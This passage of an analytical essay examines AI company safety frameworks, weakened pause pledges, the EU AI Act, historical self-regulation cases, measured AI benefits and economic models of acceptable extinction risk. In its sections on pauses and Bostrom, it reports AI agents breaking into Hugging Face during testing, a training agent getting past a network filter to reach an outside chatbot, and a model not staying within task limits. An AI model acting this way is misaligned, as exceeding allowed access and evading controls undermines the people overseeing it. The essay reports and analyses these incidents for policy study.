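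Exceptions to safety rules have spread between companies, as the rules themselves have. Anthropic's first policy said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to say it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that this would add only a little to the risk. Google DeepMind introduced a comparable idea in February 2025, part of which it later removed, and OpenAI introduced one in April 2025. Williams and colleagues found that under at least six of the thirteen frameworks, companies judged risk partly by comparison with competitors' models.

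The dates don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic, because all these companies face the same competition. But anyone who credits Anthropic's example for the frameworks can't consistently rule it out as a cause of the exceptions.

OpenAI's version has stricter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Williams and colleagues still doubt that any company could apply such a clause reliably, because developers struggle to measure their own models' abilities and know much less about the safeguards in other companies' models.

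The clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk. If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, a second seems to make no difference. Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. The argument is even less convincing for accidents, since bad medical advice from one company's chatbot harms more people if a second company's chatbot starts giving it too. For loss of control, they give the example of two models that each carry a 1 per cent risk and together carry almost 2 per cent.

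Even if every company measured everything correctly, the least careful one could still set the standard for all of them when each bases its safeguards on what the others do. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company would have little hope of persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people. Their brief, which has not gone through formal peer review, analyses the wording of policies, so it shows what companies have allowed themselves to do, not how often they have done it.

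### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop even if other developers continued. The company argues in its new policy, quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to be bound by such a promise "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

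In the invented figures, the total risk falls from 9.7 to 7.8 per cent if the careful company stops for good and its rivals carry on as before. Stopping would make the world less safe only if the company had been cutting its rivals' risk by more than a quarter and lost that influence when it stopped. That is possible, since a company with no recent models would have less to teach and fewer people listening. But stopping might also be the most persuasive example a leading company could set.

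*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. One of its experts said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

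By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause if their competitors stopped too. Such an offer has some value, since an arms-control treaty is also a promise to stop if others do. But a treaty also specifies what each side must do and who will check. The institute notes that the companies had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

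OpenAI, which has never made safety its distinguishing purpose as much as Anthropic has, made the most extensive pauses of 2026. Axios reported in August that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

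Anthropic stopped its outside cyber tests in August and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's list is longer, but it was mostly responding to its own failures, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the list doesn't show that it is the more careful company. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop part of its work for weeks without waiting for anyone else. They also suggest that a public accident is more likely than a written pledge to make a company stop.

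### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), at least 80 people signed the statement, including several winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal.

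The letter's signatories want very different things. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of human extinction in public but in private are "pedal to the metal". Guillaume Verdon, who also signed, wants people to build AI as fast as possible, so he presumably doesn't object to Anthropic's speed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, says in Constantin (2026), *'Not a safe AI company'*, that the signatories all see a danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, run AI companies. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter is an accusation about Anthropic's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

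Three people connected with the AI Safety Index signed: Tegmark, institute president Anthony Aguirre, and panel member David Krueger. This doesn't necessarily contradict the index's rankings, since a company can rank first even if every company fails on the most important measure.

Anthropic's own documents firmly support the charge that it is racing to build self-improving AI. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the company's filing with the American financial regulator describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it published the new policy and Kaplan explained it to the press.

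The evidence on lobbying is mixed. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, than the one that passed. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended it as a way to get stronger national rules, including one letting the government ask a court to block dangerous models, but promised to revise it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always said it would want in exchange for overriding state law.

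Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's questions about the statement. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September the company had answered similar criticism from a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That defends Anthropic's own models, but Coxon had also objected to the race. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the company's staff understand the dangers well but are trying to get there first because they believe no rival would be as responsible. If every company's staff believed this about their own company, they would all race, and at most one company's staff could be right.

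### Amodei's costly choices

The fullest defence of the company is Amodei's reply in October to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode. Calvin had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed hard to square with its warnings, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, the end of the pledge to pause, and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a setup mistake. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the draft bill and one public comment better. He defended the rest, and offered a list of choices that had cost the company money or put it at risk:

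- It supported SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular.
- Its filters for dangerous biology are so strict that they also block legitimate biologists.
- It had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June.
- It refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, which led to a clash with the US government.
- It doesn't sell to companies under Chinese control, and it supports limits on chip exports to China even though some of its business partners object.

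These choices are good evidence of sincerity. Albergotti, a technology journalist, reached the same view a year earlier, writing that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Some of the choices may also have helped the company, since export limits hold back Chinese competitors, but it gained nothing obvious by annoying biologists.

However, we can't judge how much a choice reduced the total risk by how much Anthropic gave up to make it. The delay to Mythos gave defenders several months to repair their software, which helped them regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did. The refusal over military use probably achieved less, because other developers were also seeking defence work. The biology filters make it harder to misuse Claude, but Amodei says that competitors now advertise their own filters as more permissive, which is the opposite of a race to the top. SB 53, by contrast, binds Anthropic's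 rivals even if they wouldn't follow its example voluntarily.

### A test from the chemical industry

Other industries have also promised to hold themselves to higher standards, and researchers have been able to check the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their pollution and safety records. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for companies that broke that promise.

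*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with non-members between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox totaled each plant's toxic emissions, weighted by toxicity, and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

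Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, who studied the programme in 2013, also found that members polluted more than comparable non-members, but they estimated that membership had cut plant accidents by more than half. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary promises work better for harms that the company itself would suffer.

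An AI company pays for some of the harm it causes, such as a leak of its customers' data, but it would pay for only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. The comparison with Responsible Care is loose, because that was a programme for a whole industry and Anthropic is a single company, but it gives a reason to trust enforced rules more than a good example. Illinois has passed SB 315, a law requiring independent audits of AI developers. If Anthropic has lowered the total risk by much, it has probably done so by helping to pass laws like SB 53, which is also why its critics care so much about what it tells legislators in private.

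## Can a general-purpose technology be judged as a whole?

On the same day, one language model may help a widow write to her bank, a biologist choose a protein for a new drug to act on, and a criminal look for flaws in a hospital's software. Judging whether the model is good or bad on balance means adding up the effects of all these uses, and the total doesn't show most of the important differences between them.

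Suppose, with invented figures, that a model saves office workers time worth $900 million a year, speeds up drug research by an amount worth $200 million, and helps criminals steal $300 million. Its benefits exceed its harms by $800 million, so the model is beneficial on the whole. But a filter that prevented two-thirds of the thefts and cost researchers $20 million would raise the balance to $980 million, and nobody could tell that from the total. The total also doesn't show that the people who lose their savings aren't the office workers who save time.

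### Judging the use or judging the model

Regulators can avoid a single verdict by judging each use separately, which makes sense because the harm a mistake does depends on the setting. A model that sometimes confuses two names is a nuisance in a recipe app but a danger in a hospital pharmacy. Usefulness also depends on the setting. Narayanan, in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, points out that although AI can pass the bar exam, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

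However, a regulator can judge only the uses it knows about. A hospital will explain what its diagnostic software is for, but a fraudster won't disclose a phishing scheme. Judging AI by its uses also misses harm that occurs before a product exists, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If 5,000 products rely on one model, inspectors who examine each product separately may miss a flaw in all of them, because the firms selling them usually can't see inside the model.

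Judging the model could catch a flaw where the developer can fix it for everyone. But examiners can't foresee everything people will do with a model. In a note reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, the EU's legislators acknowledge that a model's full range of abilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market. A test of the model also can't show whether an employer uses it to reject job applicants unfairly. And strict rules for the model can burden every user to stop a few criminals.

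### What the EU AI Act does

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines the two approaches. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk for uses of AI. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, such as software that marks exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan. Uses at the third level mainly require openness. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most AI falls into the fourth level, minimal risk.

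The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it fail), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models.

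According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent, even if it falls below that threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

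For most language models, training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens raises the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. The two models would probably be almost equally capable, but the presumption would apply only to the second.

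The threshold is easy to check, but it measures how much computing a developer used, which is only loosely related to danger. It is also becoming outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10²⁵ in the text in force on 27 July.

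Some dangerous systems may escape both sets of rules. The largest version of Evo 2, the genome model, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It probably doesn't count as general-purpose in any case, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk uses. The reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

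| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most openness rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and education |
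| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

High-risk systems on sale before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The ninth ban shows how a regulator can judge a use and a model together. A company breaks the ban by selling a system designed to make such images. Selling a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them also breaks it, if the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. Whether a general image generator is legal to sell can therefore depend on its safeguards, but a user who draws a birthday card with an illegally sold one doesn't break the ban.

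The Commission can now inspect AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines for banned practices can reach 7 per cent or €35 million (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security and outside testing, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Enforcement has begun, but it is too early to know whether the law makes anyone safer.

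### Late benefits and late harms

Even a careful regulator can judge a technology too early. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economist Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity, and compared them with electric motors. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

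In steam-powered factories, one engine drove the machines through long shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David calculated that the spread of these motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

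This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, and it makes today's small gains from AI weak evidence that the gains will stay small. But a new AI model reaches people through computers and phones they already own, while electricity needed power stations, wires and new buildings. Electricity is also a famous example because it succeeded. If people can explain every missing benefit by saying that electricity took 40 years, no evidence could show that a technology had disappointed.

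The harm from leaded petrol took decades to measure. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and drivers could feel the improvement. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease, and others warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. But a committee advising the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and for about 40 years the industry paid for most of the research.

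In the 1970s, studies of children linked even low levels of lead to lower intelligence. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Researchers estimated in 2022 that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person.

Experts suspected from the start that leaded petrol was dangerous, but half a century passed before anyone measured the harm to the public. AI could also cause slow, widespread harm that early incident reports would miss, for example if children who rely on chatbots learn less. The history of leaded petrol is a good reason not to let AI developers control most of the evidence about their own models.

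The comparison also fails because the lead compound stayed the same for decades, so researchers had time to study its effects, whereas a finding about a chatbot from 2024 may not apply to its replacement. Lead was also a separate ingredient with one purpose. Refiners could remove it and people could keep their cars, so nobody had to judge the petrol engine as a whole. Developers can sometimes remove a dangerous ability from an AI model, but that ability is often closely connected to useful ones.

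### What people have gained so far

Programming has some of the best evidence on AI's economic benefits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many people in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The gains after adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrank at each step towards a finished product:

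| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. In their model, if AI multiplies the amount of code by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *θ* is how strongly that stage's output depends on the supply of code and *ρ* is how easily code can replace human effort. They estimate *ρ* at −3, which means that replacement is hard. If *θ* is one-half (an invented figure), doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

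They also examined four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet.

The study wasn't randomised, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to become busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying two coding tools that don't use AI, and found that these had very small effects. Their main data come from public projects, so they may miss gains inside companies. The estimate for releases also excludes most developers, because few had released anything shortly before adopting AI.

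In medicine, a Swedish trial called MASAI provides some of the strongest evidence. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women having breast X-rays to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, and usually only the riskiest images went to two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while standard screening found 5.0. AI screening didn't cause significantly more false alarms, and it cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

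Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that women discovered between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. The trial hasn't shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths. The software is a narrow system, so its success is a benefit of AI but is little evidence of a chatbot's value.

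To study chatbots' effect on employment, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations by 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

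American payroll records suggest a different result for young people. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to those in less exposed jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the same jobs did not fall similarly. Both results could be right, since an average across all ages can hide losses among beginners, and firms can stop hiring without cutting anyone's pay. The American study is weaker evidence about cause, because other changes could have affected the same jobs. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026.

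The most often promised benefits are much larger. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. His company sells AI, and no study has measured anything close to that rate of progress. Even AlphaFold has so far mostly helped research.

Insilico Medicine has gone further with rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. The company used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the drug. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, reported in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the group on a placebo. The result justifies a larger trial, but only 18 patients received that dose, so it doesn't yet show that the drug is a cure.

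## How much catastrophic risk would the benefits justify?

The benefits researchers have measured so far, such as faster coding and better breast screening, wouldn't justify a serious risk of human extinction. People who think the risk may be worth taking have much larger benefits in mind, including incomes growing five times as fast as now and lives lasting centuries. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have built simple models of how much risk such benefits would justify. Nobody can measure most of the inputs, but the models show which assumptions matter most.

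### Charles Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones imagines a society with a powerful AI. Each year of use makes everyone richer but also carries a small chance of killing everyone. The society has to choose *T*, the number of years to use the AI before stopping for good.

Suppose the average person's yearly consumption starts at *c*₀ and grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs. After *T* years it reaches *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*). If the risk of extinction is *d* a year, humanity survives with probability e^(−*dT*). To keep things simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as happening at once, after which any survivors consume *c* every year for ever. A person gets utility, or wellbeing, of *u*(*c*) from each year of life, and death counts as zero. The society therefore chooses *T* to maximise the chance of survival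 times utility:

e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The size of the population and the weight given to future years multiply this whole expression, so they don't change the best *T*.

Running the AI a little longer costs *d* × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die and lose everything. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which is when

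*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a standard American estimate that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million. That makes a year worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent a year, *g*/*d* is 10, so the society should use the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, *g*/*d* is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the society should never use the AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures. He also chose a very generous growth rate, since the American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years.

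### Why the value of extra money matters so much

How long it takes for the value of a year of life to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. When it is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

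If starting consumption is 1, then with logarithmic utility, *u*(*c*) and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln *c*. They reach 10 when ln *c* is 4, at which point people consume 55 times as much as at the start. At 10 per cent growth this takes 4/0.10, or 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

With risk aversion of 2, *u*(*c*) is 7 − 1/*c* and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. That takes ln(1.57)/0.10, or about 4.5 years, and the risk is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4 per cent. These results match the ones in Jones's paper:

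| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

The answers differ so much because, with risk aversion of 2, utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The first doubling of consumption provides half of that possible gain. If the society used the AI for 40 years, utility would reach 6.98, but with a 67 per cent chance of survival its expected value would be only 4.7, much worse than the utility of 6 from never using the AI. With logarithmic utility, the same 40 years would raise utility to 10 and its expected value to 6.7.

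Jones trusts the cautious results more. With logarithmic utility, the fuller version of his model implies that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

People in the same society can also reasonably disagree. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a year and everyone has risk aversion of 2. The average person wouldn't use the AI at all, but someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. They would want to use the AI for more than five years and accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

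### If AI also makes people live longer

Jones's second model compares two futures in more detail. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but there is a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If risk aversion is 2, society should accept that risk only if it is below 4.9 per cent. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the cutoff would rise only to 7.1 per cent.

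Better medicine would raise the cutoff much more. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, but in this model an extra year of life keeps its value. Jones gives a simpler example in which each person lives for a fixed number of years. If AI doubled that number, a society that wanted to maximise the total years lived would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

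*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Those figures are opinions, but if they are roughly right, halving the death rate would justify the risk in Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, and faster growth alone would not.

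### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's first paper leaves out the possibility of paying to make AI safer. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on reducing its risks. Jones compares such spending with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's economic output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

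If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's yearly output per person of about $85,000. But spending may remove only part of the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction over ten years. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half.

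On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American a year. This would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk were half as large, the best share would be 8.3 per cent. These results ignore future generations. If people also gave some weight to one future generation as large as today's population, the share would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

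Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well the spending works. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. But in 33 per cent of them the best amount was nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, for instance, spending nothing would be best if money could remove only a tenth of the risk.

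Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, so the 15.8 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. It might also be impossible to spend that much well, since only so many people know how to make AI safer. Jones's argument that current spending is probably too low is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on an exact figure and holds even if people care only about themselves.

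### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for accepting much higher risks to build superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people's abilities. Bostrom compares building it to having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive now will eventually die.

He first assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

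(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The cutoff falls sharply under other assumptions. It is 33 per cent if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives. Many people also care less about years in the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this in later versions by giving each year of life 3 per cent less weight than the year before. Bostrom gives the first two cutoffs below, and the others follow from his formulas:

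| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| AI raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| AI raises it from 40 to 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% | 44% |
| The same, but life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| 60 years, with future years discounted by 3% | 15% |

The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on counting a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Bostrom's fuller models also allow for people who value each extra year less as their lives get longer, which lowers the cutoff in the fourth row from 72 to about 61 per cent.

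### Launch now or wait?

A choice between launching immediately and never launching leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Bostrom adds this in a second model, where safety research steadily reduces the risk of a launch while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Without discounting, his solution is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With 40 years left to live, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and *m*₁ is about 0.07 per cent. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 10.5 per cent as a continuous rate, and society should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent.

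At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal. If the risk started at 50 per cent, it would take 9.4 years to fall to this level.

A fuller version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discounts future years by 3 per cent, makes life twice as good after a successful launch, and gives extra years of life a declining value. The best delays include:

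| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

If research works very quickly, a short delay is enough. If it works very slowly, waiting achieves little, so a long delay makes sense only when the initial risk is very high.

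However, these delays are probably too short, because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 62 million, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive today won't die for decades, so fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 per cent risk, instead of 18.6 per cent. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but waiting would still lead to far fewer deaths at first than Bostrom's figures imply.

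### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to work best just after developers have built a system that could become superintelligent but before they launch it. Researchers could then study that system instead of weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

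Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready. Six months of study reduces it to 10 per cent, another year reduces it to 6 per cent, and after that it falls by only half a percentage point a year. With an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, the first six months reduce the risk by ten points, while about one per cent of people die during the delay. The next year reduces it by four points, while a little over two per cent die. In a further year, more people would die than the reduction in risk would be expected to save, so the society should launch after 18 months. The same is true if the death rate is 0.8 per cent.

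This is why Bostrom favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, even speeding up development is worthwhile because the most productive period of research then starts sooner.

This advice assumes that the danger begins at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A far more capable system might do much worse damage while researchers were studying it. If so, rushing to build it would make the danger arrive sooner, and some of the safety work should be done before the system is built, even if that is slower.

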